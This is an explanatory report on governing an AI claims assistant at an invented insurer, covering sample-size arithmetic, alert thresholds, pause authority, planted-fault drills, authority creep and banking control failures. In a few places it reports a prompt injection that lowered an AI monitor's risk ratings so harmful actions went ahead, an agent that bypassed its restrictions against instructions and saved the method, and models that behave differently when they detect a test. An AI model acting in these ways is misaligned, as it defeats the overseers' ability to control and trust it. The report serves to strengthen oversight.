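
In the first, the insurer's assistant sends 10,000 letters a month, and 2% of them contain a serious mistake. Staff want to know whether the rate has risen to 3%, so they compare a random sample of letters from an earlier period with one from a later period. They accept a 5% chance of reporting a change when there was none (the significance level), and they want an 80% chance of noticing a real rise to 3% (the power). In the standard formula for comparing two proportions, these choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84. The number of letters needed from each period is

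(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

At 200 checks a month, collecting the later sample takes 19 months. By then the insurer will have sent about 1,900 more faulty letters than it would have at the old rate. If the vendor updates the system weekly, the sample will also mix more than 80 versions, so the insurer can't learn much from it about the version in use.

If the insurer already knows the 2% rate precisely from a very large earlier test, it needs only about 1,750 new letters, or nine months of checks. Large changes are much easier to detect, and a jump from 2% to 6% takes fewer than 400 letters from each period, or about two months. A monthly sample of 200 is therefore useful for catching a sharp decline but nearly useless for catching a slow one. For slow declines, the insurer would do better to use its fixed set of test cases, which can give an answer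 within a day if it contains several thousand.

In the second calculation, the evidence already exists, but people look at it only at a quarterly review, which refers problems to a monthly committee. A problem that begins at a random time waits on average half of each interval, or about 45 days for the review and 15 for the committee. A system updated weekly changes about eight more times during those 60 days, so the committee would be discussing a version that nobody uses. In the worst case, the wait is about 120 days, or 17 updates.

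These averages assume that nobody coordinates the two meetings. If the committee always meets the day after the review, the second wait almost disappears. More frequent meetings also help, but with a monthly review and a weekly committee, a finding would still wait 18 or 19 days on average, so severe findings need a route that skips both meetings.

Legal deadlines can be much shorter than 60 days. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires a serious incident to be reported within 2 days if it causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days if it causes a death, and 15 days otherwise. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An employee who learns of such a risk has to be able to reach the legal team the same day.

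### Choosing samples and alarm levels

Staff can estimate the overall error rate from a fixed random sample, but the sample may include very few of the cases where errors do most harm. In the previous section's example, an update raised the error rate from 8% to 40% for customers writing in their second language, who made 5% of claims. A random sample of 200 claims would include about 10 from these customers, with about 4 errors, up from about 1 before the update. If the insurer can identify these customers and takes 100 of the 200 checks from their claims, staff would expect to find about 40 errors in those claims instead of 8, and would be very unlikely to miss the change.

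Such risk-based sampling works only for risks someone has thought of, and a plain average of the results would overstate the overall error rate. The insurer should probably choose half its checks at random and half from cases where errors are likely or costly. Naveed and colleagues suggest giving priority to high-risk decisions and to cases where two monitors disagree. They also recommend checking some cases that no monitor flagged, which is the only way to learn what the monitors miss.

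The number of acceptable false alarms depends on how many alerts people can read. Suppose that 200 of the month's 10,000 letters contain a serious mistake, that one employee has 30 hours a month to read flagged letters, and that each takes ten minutes. She can read 180. The insurer can choose between two invented settings for its monitor:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty letters flagged | 180 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
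| Good letters flagged | 490 | 49 |
| Hours needed to read every flagged letter | 112 | 28 |
| Faulty letters found in 30 hours | About 48 | 120 |

The sensitive setting flags more of the faulty letters, but the employee finds fewer of them because most of the letters she reads are harmless. If the insurer hired three more people to read letters, the sensitive setting would be better. Sorting the flagged letters by likely harm would also help. For rare and very serious events, such as the system gaining an unapproved power to make payments, the insurer should accept almost any number of false alarms.

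### Who may stop the system and who may report a problem

In the matrix from an earlier section, the claims manager on call can stop the system without consulting anyone. The insurer could also let any claims handler or engineer on duty pause it. An unnecessary four-hour pause at 50 claims an hour leaves staff with 200 claims to sort by hand, which is usually less of a problem than sending wrong payments all weekend. To keep pauses short, the insurer can require whoever pauses the system to notify the claims manager at once, while the head of claims keeps the authority to restart it. Staff also have to trust that nobody will punish them for a mistaken pause made in good faith.

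Pausing a system can be unsafe. If a hospital switches off software that warns of falling blood pressure, patients may be worse off than with a faulty version. For such a system, staff need a restricted mode or a tested replacement, and they should be allowed to stop the system without permission only if they switch to that fallback.

Software can also stop itself when it crosses a limit, which is useful overnight, when staff may be unavailable. Naveed and colleagues advise introducing automatic responses in stages. The software first recommends an action to staff, then carries it out with a person's approval, and finally acts alone once it has proved reliable. The insurer could start with responses that are easy to reverse, such as holding payments for an hour.

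Monitors cover only what someone chose to measure. Employees and customers may notice other problems, as people who report fraud often do, so they need ways to report them. A claims handler who thinks the system treats some customers unfairly may hesitate to tell the head of claims, who approved the system. The organisation should therefore let her report to the second line or internal audit through a protected channel, keep her name confidential, and forbid retaliation. Someone should also tell her what happened to the report, or she may not report the next problem.

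Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers. Six clearly described channels through which users or others could report problems, and four clearly described protected or internal routes for employees to raise concerns. The frameworks don't cover everything the companies do internally, and they can't show whether employees trust the channels enough to use them.

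The main obstacles for users are the effort of reporting a problem and not knowing that they can. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when unhappy. One participant was unsure where to report a model's odd behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The insurer can avoid that confusion by printing a single contact address on every letter and having staff sort the messages. Customers shouldn't need to know that an AI system was involved in a decision before they can complain about it.

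### Drills and planted faults

The only way to know whether a signal would travel the whole path is to send one. In a drill, people rehearse the response to an invented problem. With a planted fault, someone secretly introduces a real but harmless error and waits to see who finds it. The insurer could plant:

- letters with known mistakes among the drafts that handlers read
- an unapproved permission on an account that can't reach real money
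- a complaint from an invented customer
- a break in the data that one of the monitors receives

The last one tests for a failure that is easy to overlook, because a monitor that receives no data raises no alarms and can look like one that has found no problems. Ranganathan and colleagues list missing data and badly configured alerts among the causes of late detection at Microsoft.

For each test, the organiser records when the first alert appeared, when a person read it, when someone decided what to do, and when the action took effect. If the alert came after ten minutes and the decision after two days, buying a better monitor won't help much. At least one drill a year should include switching the system off at a quiet hour, so that staff find out whether the engineer on call has the access to do it and whether they can sort claims by hand.

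One person outside the test should hold a list of every planted fault and remove any that could reach a customer. The organiser should also exclude planted faults from the error statistics. Small tests give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If handlers catch 14 of 20 planted letters, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Real mistakes may also be subtler than planted ones.

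Rao and colleagues note that some models behave differently when they detect a test or a monitor, so an AI agent that passes up a staged chance to misbehave may still misbehave in ordinary work. This problem affects tests of the people and the escalation path less, because a planted complaint or permission doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

There is little evidence that these practices improve the oversight of AI systems. Naveed and colleagues recommend testing monitors on past incidents or planted faults before relying on them, but give no results showing that organisations which do so catch more failures. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI, where many of the monitor's roughly 1,000 alerts came from deliberate internal tests. The monitor can therefore catch at least some staged misbehaviour and pass it to human reviewers, but OpenAI's figures don't include a comparison with a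 company that runs no such tests.

The argument for drills is therefore mostly practical. They take few resources and produce a result within a day, but the result goes out of date as the system changes. Naveed and colleagues advise reviewing thresholds and alerts after every update to the model, its instructions, its tools or the policies around it. These updates are also a good time to repeat the drill by planting the old faults again.

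## Changing who holds authority while the system is in use

The insurer decided who would have authority over its assistant before the assistant went live. Since then, the vendor has replaced the language model several times, and the assistant now has a memory and can pay small claims. The head of claims' authority has not changed since the first day, although the system she oversees is now very different.

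Whether a person's authority over the system should change while it is in use depends on what that authority covers. People who want adjustable authority are mostly thinking about how much the system may do by itself, while those who want fixed authority are mostly thinking about who decides that. An organisation can adjust how much the system may do without changing who decides, though keeping the two separate takes some care.

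### The case against fixing authority in advance

Erpenbach points out in *Board Oversight of AI* that a system's practical role can change while its approval, documents and place on the risk register stay the same. A company may approve a tool for summarising documents and later use it to rank them, which carries different legal risks. A recommendation can become the decision if the people who receive it stop disagreeing with it. Neither change needs new software, so a version check would miss both. Fixed authority relies on claims about people, the system and review dates, and the claim about the system fails first. The person who signed the approval is then answerable for a role she never reviewed.

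Permissions can also widen gradually, without an overall decision. Saxena's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* describes payment systems at banks that began by flagging anomalies and waiting for a person to act. As the systems proved reliable, the banks relaxed the confirmation requirements, raised the limits on what the systems could do alone, and connected them to more software. Each step was reasonable, but "no one made the decision at all," Saxena writes, and eighteen months later the banks had high-risk systems that they still governed as cautious pilots.

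An invented history of the insurer's assistant shows how this can happen:

| Month | What the assistant may do | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft letters, which a handler sends | Head of claims |
| 5 | Send routine letters by itself | A team leader, to clear a backlog |
| 9 | Pay claims of up to £100 | Head of claims |
| 13 | Update customers' bank details | IT operations, while connecting two systems |
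| 18 | Pay claims of up to £500 | Head of claims |

By month 18, the assistant can change a customer's bank details and then send £500 to the new account. The head of claims approved both payment limits without knowing that the assistant could change bank details, and nobody approved the combination of the two abilities.

It's hard to say how common this is. Saxena draws on conversations with unnamed banks and payment networks, and works for an institute that promotes its own tool for classifying such systems. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem "authority creep" and counts it among the dominant failures in practice, but its evidence for this is Saxena's article.

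Older research on accidents helps explain why the small steps tend to go in the same direction. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, observed that work always leaves people some freedom in how to do it. Managers press for efficiency and staff look for the least effort, and together these pressures push everyday practice towards the limit of what is safe. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, people in different parts of the shipping business made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, each trying to save time or money in their own area. None of them could judge how well the ship was protected overall, because that depended on what the others had decided.

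Rasmussen also noted that technology was changing much faster than management structures, and that legislation was slower still. He thought that rules passed down from the top could work in a stable society but not in a fast-changing one. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies system safety, has argued that a safety control can lose its effect because something around it changes, even if the control itself does not. The team leader's decision in month 5 to let routine letters go out unread was fairly safe while the assistant could only write.

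The person who knows most about the system can also change. The handler who reads forty of the assistant's letters a day probably knows more about how it currently behaves than the head of claims, who last saw a test report in January. The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe organisations, such as aircraft carriers, that do dangerous work with few serious accidents. When trouble starts, these organisations let whoever knows most about the problem make the decisions, regardless of rank. Weick and Sutcliffe call this deference to expertise. At the insurer, the handler would have to send a message and wait for someone else to decide.

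If the head of claims signs whatever the lead data scientist recommends, the data scientist effectively makes the decision. Economists distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (actual control over the decision). A responsibility matrix records only formal authority.

The most radical objection is that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a machine that rewrites its own rules. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having a choice. An operating manual normally transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

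Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The operator followed the manual. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but couldn't have predicted this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. The lift has to make mistakes to learn, so nobody can remove them all in advance. Like the manual, an approval given before launch goes out of date as the system changes.

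This argument fits the insurer's fraud flag, which learns every night from investigators' choices. It fits a rented language model less well, because someone did decide to replace the old version, though at another company.

### The case for keeping it fixed

Matthias's argument is about control over particular results. The head of claims can't predict what the fraud flag will do with tomorrow's claims, but she can decide whether it runs, on which claims, and with what checks. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning. Similarly, the head of claims can be responsible for keeping a learning system in use, even if nobody could have foreseen a particular mistake.

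Some later philosophers think that harm from AI usually has too many responsible people, not too few. This is closer to what Saxena describes in lending, where the product team owns the model, engineers own the infrastructure and compliance owns the policy, so each can say another is responsible when a customer challenges a decision. Moving authority from person to person would make this worse, because an investigator trying to find out who was responsible for a wrong payment would first have to establish who held authority at the time.

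Fixed authority is also harder for people to argue their way around. In Rasmussen's account, practice drifted because the people closest to the work, who are often the ones with the expertise, adapted it under pressure to save money. Letting them also widen the system's permissions would remove an obstacle to that drift. Requiring a signature from outside the team works partly because it is inconvenient.

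Software that decides when to involve a person can also be manipulated. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a system in which an AI monitor rated each action an AI agent proposed and paused any action rated 3 out of 10 or higher until a person decided. The system's developers tested it by adding a fake user message to the text the monitor read. The average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs it was low enough for the action to go ahead. A fixed rule, such as requiring a human signature for any payment over £500, doesn't depend on a rating that can be manipulated in this way.

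A company that has fixed who holds authority can still change it later. ICAEW thinks that how a company organises its people matters less than whether they understand their roles and can fulfil them. It also notes that second-line compliance checks now often run automatically and continuously alongside the first line's work. A board that treats the lines as activities can reassign an activity when the system changes, provided whoever takes it over is objective enough. Erpenbach, despite her criticism, calls approval workflows and audit trails the backbone of responsible use. She would also have the company check regularly that the system still influences the same decisions as when the company approved it, and reopen the approval after major updates, changes of provider and new connections.

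*Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes a global bank that reassigned authority over an AI fraud-detection system already in use. The bank's executives said the main problem was how people handled the system's alerts rather than its predictions. Alerts went to the wrong team, or nobody took the next step, and customer-service staff sometimes contacted clients before anyone had confirmed a fraud. The bank mapped the process, gave fraud analysts clearer authority to close weak alerts, and told customer service to wait for the analysts' review. It made these changes through an ordinary formal revision, without any mechanism that moved authority automatically. The bank reports fewer delays but gives no figures.

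A formal revision can take weeks, however. If the vendor updates the model every Monday, some adjustments have to happen without a meeting.

### Matching controls to the kind of system

Lanzolla and colleagues would give different systems different controls from the start. They ask whether a system keeps learning in use, and how far its mistakes can spread:

| | Mistakes stay within one task | Mistakes spread widely |
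|---|---|---|
| Static system | Rules and tests set in advance | The same, plus controls on how errors spread |
| System that learns in use | Rules and tests, plus checks on results | All of these |

Checking results matters more for learning systems because staff often can't reconstruct how the system reached a decision, but they can still judge whether the outcome was fair and correct. To control the spread of errors, an organisation has to map which other systems depend on the learning system, including those at other companies.

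In another example, a bank's committee wrote down the risk level of each AI use, the controls required at that level, and who could approve changes to the model and under what conditions. The bank then built these requirements into its lending software so that relationship managers couldn't skip a validation step. Exceptions needed sign-off from both the business and the risk side. This is a fairly pure example of fixed authority, though the bank set it separately for each use.

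Lanzolla and colleagues interviewed people at seven organisations, including Microsoft, Nasdaq and Lloyds, between 2022 and 2025, and read public documents from more than 40 other financial institutions. They didn't measure whether companies with matched controls had fewer failures. Their grid also depends on someone noticing when a system moves from one cell to another. The insurer's assistant was static and narrow in month 1 but was neither by month 18. A rented model may count as static because it doesn't learn from use, but if the vendor replaces it every month, the insurer has much the same problem as it would with a model that learns. Saxena's institute asks for a new classification whenever a system's powers, tools or access to data materially change, which would have required one in month 13, when the assistant was connected to bank details.

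### Adjusting how much weight the AI's advice gets

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats authority as a number that can change at every decision. The organisation needs an established method that it trusts, which Dixon calls the reference, and mixes its advice with the AI's:

action taken = α × AI's advice + (1 − α) × reference advice

The organisation ignores the AI if α is 0 and follows it completely if α is 1. Suppose the AI advises a fund to hold 80% of its money in shares and the reference method advises 40%. With α at 0.25, the fund holds 50%.

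To choose α, the organisation tracks its estimate of how likely each hidden condition is, such as a calm market or a crisis. It updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the weight the AI's new evidence gives that condition and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If it thought a crisis was 30% likely and the AI's evidence favours a crisis by 60 to 40, the new probability of a crisis is (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 39%.

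Dixon then calculates a quantity called Belief-at-Risk:

Belief-at-Risk = H × (1 + D) × C

H is high when the organisation is unsure which condition holds, D is high when its beliefs have just shifted sharply, and C is the loss it expects given those beliefs. The method picks the α with the best expected return after subtracting penalties for financial risk, for straying from the reference, for intervening, and for Belief-at-Risk multiplied by α. Uncertainty therefore adds no penalty when the AI has no influence. The calculation also accounts for how today's choice affects what the organisation can learn later. The AI's stated confidence doesn't raise α by itself.

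Dixon compared this method with five simpler ones in simulated markets. One kept α constant. The others set it using the AI's stated confidence, its past reliability, a strong pull back towards the reference, or rules in the style of SR 11-7, the American banking guidance that regulators withdrew in April. All six had the same information, and Dixon ran 100 simulations for each of four levels of AI quality. The adaptive method had the best governance score when the AI was fragile, improving or good. The SR 11-7 rules came second in all three cases, and were fairly close when the AI was fragile (0.039 against 0.048). When the AI was always poor, the strong pull towards the reference did slightly better than the adaptive method.

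Some of that advantage comes from the choice of score, which rewards the balance of value and risk that the adaptive method tries to achieve. On investment performance alone, its average rank was third of six, level with the method that relied on the AI's stated confidence. Average yearly growth in a separate set of 500 simulations per scenario is easier to interpret:

| Simulated AI | Reference alone | AI alone | Adaptive mix |
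|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The mix prevented most of the damage from a bad or fragile AI, but lost much of the benefit of a good one. With the fragile AI, it did about as well as ignoring the AI.

Dixon also replayed real market history using saved AI outputs, some of them deliberately degraded. As the quality of the AI's evidence improved, α rose from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended, but the return relative to risk (the Sharpe ratio) fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon presents the replay as a test of whether the method shifts authority as designed, rather than as proof of a good investment strategy. A manager would still want to know why results got worse as the AI gained influence. None of these tests involved an organisation using the method in live operation.

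It also suits decisions that can be made by degree better than all-or-nothing ones. A fund can hold 50% of its assets in shares, but an insurer must either refer a customer to a fraud investigator or not. The insurer could instead vary the proportion of claims that the system decides without a person.

### Permissions that depend on evidence

Another approach keeps the rule fixed but lets permissions vary with the circumstances. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, explain why a list of permissions isn't enough for agents. An agent allowed to read a confidential database and send email could leak the data, even though each step looks harmless alone. A better rule would forbid outside emails after the agent has read confidential data. People write that rule in advance, but whether the agent may send an outside email can change while it works.

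Kaptein and colleagues also doubt that people could properly review every risky action of a large group of agents. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiments.

Zabolotnii proposes a contract that lists mandatory conditions, or gates, for each consequential action. The information must be current, the component must be eligible for the task, and a qualified reviewer must be available if the action needs one. If any gate fails, or nobody knows whether it has passed, the agent can't act and must try again, use another component, ask a person, wait or stop. An approval applies to the exact version of the component, rules and data that the reviewer saw, and lapses if any of these changes before the action takes place.

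With separate gates, a good result on one can't make up for a failure on another, whereas with a single trust score it can. Zabolotnii takes an example from a vendor's documentation that adds up three risk signals, weighted 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and blocks an action if the total reaches 0.6. An action with a serious problem that triggers only the first signal scores 0.45 and is allowed. If the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, 0.25, any one signal can block the action, and for yes-or-no signals the score then blocks the same actions as the gates.

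All of Zabolotnii's tests used constructed cases, mostly involving AI agents that write code:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 63 faulty actions that the rules should block | The score with the vendor's settings let 56 through; the gates and a retuned score let none through |
| 79 faulty actions that another company's AI model wrote without seeing the gates | The gates and the retuned score both let 35 through |
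| 18 sequences in which versions, approvals or reviewers changed | The full contract handled all 18 as specified; a variant that kept old approvals handled 13 |
| 72 attempts to merge code | The contract and a conventional system with the same features both matched the AI judges every time |

The second result is the most informative. Some of the 35 were disputable, such as fake passwords that the detector ignores on purpose, but by Zabolotnii's count the gates missed 16 of the 62 faults they should have caught. A rule for combining signals cannot catch a fault that no detector notices. The last result suggests that a company could get the same benefit by adding version checks and expiring approvals to its existing software. Zabolotnii claims no more than this and leaves open whether the contract improves decisions in real use.

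### When a system changes too fast to qualify

If permission depends on evidence that expires with each new version, a frequently updated system may never get permission. Suppose the insurer will let its claims-sorting system approve quick payments on its own once staff have shown, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of its decisions are wrong. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is standard.

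If the true error rate were exactly 1%, each decision would have a 99% chance of being right, and *n* randomly chosen decisions would all be right with probability 0.99ⁿ. Staff need enough cases to bring that probability down to 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 checked cases without an error. If they find one error, they need 473 cases in total.

Staff who check 100 cases a week can finish the required checks in the third week. But if the vendor updates the model every week and each update resets the count, the count never passes 100 and the system never qualifies, even if it makes no mistakes. After 100 cases without a mistake, staff can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 3%.

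Checking 299 cases a week would triple the work, and if staff spread the checks over the week, the system would qualify just as the next version arrived. If the vendor agreed to update every four weeks instead, the insurer could use the system for only about one week in four. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. Staff may be tempted to restart the test after each error, which would eventually allow even a system that makes too many errors to pass.

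### What evidence may carry over

Adding up the checks from all versions would be easy but unsafe. Suppose the old versions got 200 cases right and the newest has a true error rate of 2%. The newest version has a 13% chance of getting through 100 cases without an error. If it did, the insurer would count 300 correct cases and let it make payments. If staff instead checked 299 cases from the new version, its chance of passing would be about 0.2%.

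A better solution is to keep the checked cases and discard the old version's score. After three weeks, staff know the right queue for 300 real claims. When an update arrives, they can run the new version on those claims and compare its answers with the known ones, which may take an hour. If it gets all 300 right, it meets the standard on its first day. Staff then use the 100 weekly checks to replace the oldest claims with recent ones, so the set includes new kinds of fraud.

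This works only if the new version wasn't trained on the test claims. The insurer retrains its own fraud model on recent claims, so its data scientists would have to leave the test claims out. They also shouldn't keep adjusting a model until it passes. If the model can give different answers for the same claim, staff need to run each claim several times.

The method works less well for drafted letters, because a new version words every letter differently and someone has to read them again. There, the insurer could count earlier checks at a discount. With 100 new checks a week and a weekly update, the results would be:

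| Value of earlier checks after each update | Highest count the system can reach | When it reaches 299 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Never |
| Half | 200 | Never |
| Four-fifths | Almost 500 | Week 5 |
| Full | No limit | Week 3 |

The discount is a judgement about how similar two versions are, so a discounted count of 299 no longer gives true 95% confidence. Keeping four-fifths of the earlier count might be reasonable after a small correction to the assistant's instructions, but it would be hard to justify after the vendor has switched to a new model. Dixon's method requires a similar judgement because it estimates the AI's reliability from past validation results. Unless the organisation discounts those results, a replacement model starts with its predecessor's reliability estimate.

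Evidence about people stays valid longer than evidence about the model. If a drill in March showed that the engineer on call could switch the system off from home, a new language model in April probably doesn't change that, though a new login system might. Evidence of failure should also carry over to the new version. If the old version treated second-language customers badly, the insurer should assume that the new one does too until a test shows otherwise.

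### Who may change the rule

Adjustable authority still depends on a rule, and changing that rule can matter more than any single approval. A manager could get around the weekly-update problem by raising the permitted error rate from 1% to 3%. Staff would then need only 99 clean cases, and the system could qualify every week without having improved. The penalty on Belief-at-Risk in Dixon's method is a similar control. In the historical replay, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2.5 cut the AI's average weight from 0.75 to 0.54.

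Joshi and colleagues suggest writing such thresholds into a formal policy that software enforces outside the AI model. Raising a threshold would then require a higher authority to approve a policy change, whereas today someone may be able to do it by quietly editing a setting. A lower authority could add to the rules but not override them. The researchers have built a prototype that permits or blocks individual actions, but the procedure for delegating rule changes remains an open problem.

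The AI system itself shouldn't be able to change the rule, and Zabolotnii's contract makes this a fixed principle. Zabolotnii describes a reported incident with an open-source agent that saved its own skills for later use. The agent discovered how to bypass its restrictions, did so although its instructions explicitly forbade it, and saved the method. Later rounds of self-improvement made the method more efficient. Nobody reviewed these changes before they took effect. Zabolotnii doesn't claim that the contract would have prevented this.

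For people, the insurer could give the power to restrict the system to whoever notices a problem, and keep the power to widen its permissions in a few named hands:

| Change | Who may make it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the system | Monitoring software, or any handler or engineer on duty | At once |
| Widen its permissions within the rule | Head of claims | After the AI risk specialist confirms the evidence |
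| Loosen the rule, such as from 1% to 3% | Chief risk officer, on the specialist's advice | After a written explanation |
| Change who holds these powers | The board's risk committee | At a formal revision |

This gives Weick and Sutcliffe's experts the authority they need in an emergency, since the handler who notices strange letters can stop them without waiting for anyone. She can't use that expertise to argue for a higher payment limit on a busy afternoon. The head of claims should review each restriction within about a day so that false alarms don't leave customers waiting. The insurer should also count how many restrictions were unnecessary.

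The insurer also needs a dated record of each rule and of who held each power. The prototype by Joshi and colleagues stores an identifier for the current policy with every decision. If a customer complains in October about a payment in March, an investigator could then look up the rule that applied in March and the person who could have stopped the payment.

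## What banks and fraud cases show about detection

Banks have used the three lines model for more than twenty years, so their failures are the longest record of how well it detects problems. Like the insurer, the banks had to notice that something had changed, get the finding to a person with authority, and act in time, though none of these cases involved overseeing AI.

Arndorfer and Minto identify four weaknesses in the model from past banking scandals:

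| Line | Weakness | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Pay rewards revenue more than control | UBS's mortgage investments |
| Second | Staff gradually adopt the views of the people they are supposed to check | None |
| Second | Staff lack the skill and seniority to challenge the first line | Société Générale |
| Third | Auditors misjudge where the risks are | UBS's internal audit |

Control staff can lose their independence without any change to the organisation chart. They may formally report to the board but talk to senior managers every day, and eventually come to see risks as the managers do. To improve incentives in the first line, Arndorfer and Minto suggest making bonuses a small part of pay and withholding them from anyone who misses a control target.

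### Société Générale and the answers nobody checked

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had secretly bet €49 billion on stock market indices, almost 400 times his desk's risk limit of €125 million. Closing the positions cost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the profits he had hidden the year before.

Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a summary of the bank's internal investigation, explains how Kerviel hid the risk of his real trades. He entered invented trades that appeared to offset the real ones, so the desk's net position, which his manager checked, stayed within the limit. The inspectors found 947 of these invented trades. Kerviel often gave them a start date far in the future, because banks confirm such trades with the other party only a few days before they start. He could then cancel each one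 before anyone tried to confirm it, and enter another.

*Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, a trade-press article, reports that the bank's controls produced 93 alerts and that staff accepted Kerviel's explanations too readily. He supported his false answers with forged emails seven times. Arndorfer and Minto note that the back office and risk control made several inquiries but that nobody challenged him forcefully enough.

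Société Générale's inspectors found that control staff rarely broke the rules but did not systematically look beyond what procedures required, so they could handle an alert correctly and still miss the fraud. In July 2007, for example, the middle office, which processes and checks trades, asked a trading assistant about a discrepancy. He asked Kerviel and passed on the explanation unchanged. The trading assistant didn't report to the trading desk, so his answer could easily have looked like independent confirmation. The insurer would make the same mistake if compliance asked the head of claims about strange letters and she repeated what the vendor had told her. Compliance would need evidence that didn't come from the vendor, such as its own test of the AI assistant.

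Supervision in the first line was weak too. Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank had no replacement until April. During those months the desk's most senior trader formally approved most of the monthly results but exercised no effective control, and in March Kerviel approved the results of his own main account. By the end of that month his hidden position had reached €5.5 billion. A responsibility matrix that labelled its columns with roles instead of names would not have shown the vacancy, because it would still have listed the desk manager as Accountable.

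The new manager had no specific knowledge of trading. He didn't use the software that explained each trader's profits or the database of the day's trades, which the inspectors believed would have revealed the fraud. Other managers missed signs that took no special expertise to recognise. Kerviel declared €25 million of profit from trading on the bank's own account, although the strategy he claimed to be using had earned about €3 million. In July a more senior manager learned that Kerviel's main account had twice borrowed €500 million, but did nothing.

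The inspectors worked for the bank and couldn't question Kerviel's former manager, so their account is incomplete. *Reports highlight SG weaknesses* describes a separate review by the accountancy firm PwC, which found that resources for support and control didn't keep up with the growth in trading. The insurer could have the same problem without any dishonesty if its assistant took on three times as many claims and the number of people checking them stayed the same.

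### UBS and the late audit report

The Swiss bank UBS lost far more than Société Générale, apparently without a deception of this kind. From the start of 2007 to mid-2008 it wrote down its investments by about $42.8 billion, mostly because of American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) reports no evidence that managers deliberately harmed the bank, or that risk staff saw the danger and ignored it.

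The largest losses came from securities that bundled mortgage debt together. UBS sold the riskier slices to investors and kept many of the safest, which had the top credit rating. It held $50 billion of them when the crisis began. The Commission found that the people building up these holdings trusted the bank's risk controls to protect it. The controls depended on far too optimistic stress tests and on systems that produced a lot of information without identifying the main dangers. Arndorfer and Minto add that news of the growing exposure was watered down in general reports before it reached top management.

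Some of UBS's competitors began to reduce their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006. In March 2007 a UBS risk committee rejected, for the time being, firm limits on the size of the bank's balance sheet. UBS bought or kept more of the securities in the second quarter, and internal reports to senior managers stayed optimistic until the middle of the year. The bank understood the extent of its exposure only in August.

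This resembles drift in an AI system, since the securities kept their top rating while the housing market behind them got worse.

UBS's internal auditors examined the trading desk that dealt in these mortgage products and found weaknesses in its controls, but they took several months to validate and finish the report. They had chosen the right desk but reported too slowly, although Arndorfer and Minto, who consider the delay critical, use the case to illustrate poor choice of audit targets. At UBS's in-house hedge fund, which accounted for about 22% of the write-downs, an audit found poor risk measurement and reporting only after the bank had closed the fund in May 2007, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

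An auditor who finds a serious weakness in a changing system should therefore not wait until the report is finished to warn the person who can restrict the system.

### Whether a fourth line would help

Arndorfer and Minto propose treating external auditors and government supervisors as a fourth line of defence for banks and insurers. These outsiders would stay independent of the company but regularly exchange information with its internal auditors, agree with them on what to examine, and discuss plans for correcting problems. Supervisors who heard about weaknesses early could act before a loss. Outsiders also see several companies, so they may notice that one is taking risks that others have abandoned.

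Arndorfer and Minto give mixed evidence for closer cooperation. The Basel Committee found that better relationships between supervisors and external auditors were associated with better audits and more effective supervision. But in a survey they cite, 70% of supervisors had access to audit information and only 50% reviewed it in their regular inspections. Inspections of audits at the most important financial institutions found shortcomings in the testing of internal controls in 27% of cases. Arndorfer and Minto knew of no study that directly examined a four-line model. They also warn that new disclosure duties can change people's behaviour for the worse, and that auditors in some countries risk being sued for sharing confidential information with a supervisor.

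The proposal's own examples don't clearly support it either. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission concedes that in the UBS case the supervisors also failed to recognise the danger in time. At Société Générale, an outsider did notice something, but people inside the bank still had to pass it on. The derivatives exchange Eurex sent the bank questions in November 2007. Kerviel's direct manager was the only one of his superiors who knew about them, and he paid them too little attention.

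Turner (2022), in *Three lines of defence*, reports a more basic objection: the three lines are a company's own arrangement for staying within the risk it has agreed to take, and it shouldn't need a regulator to tell it when it has taken too much. The company also doesn't control supervisors, so it can't count on them to look at the right moment. Other critics, cited by Schuett, think extra lines would over-complicate the model.

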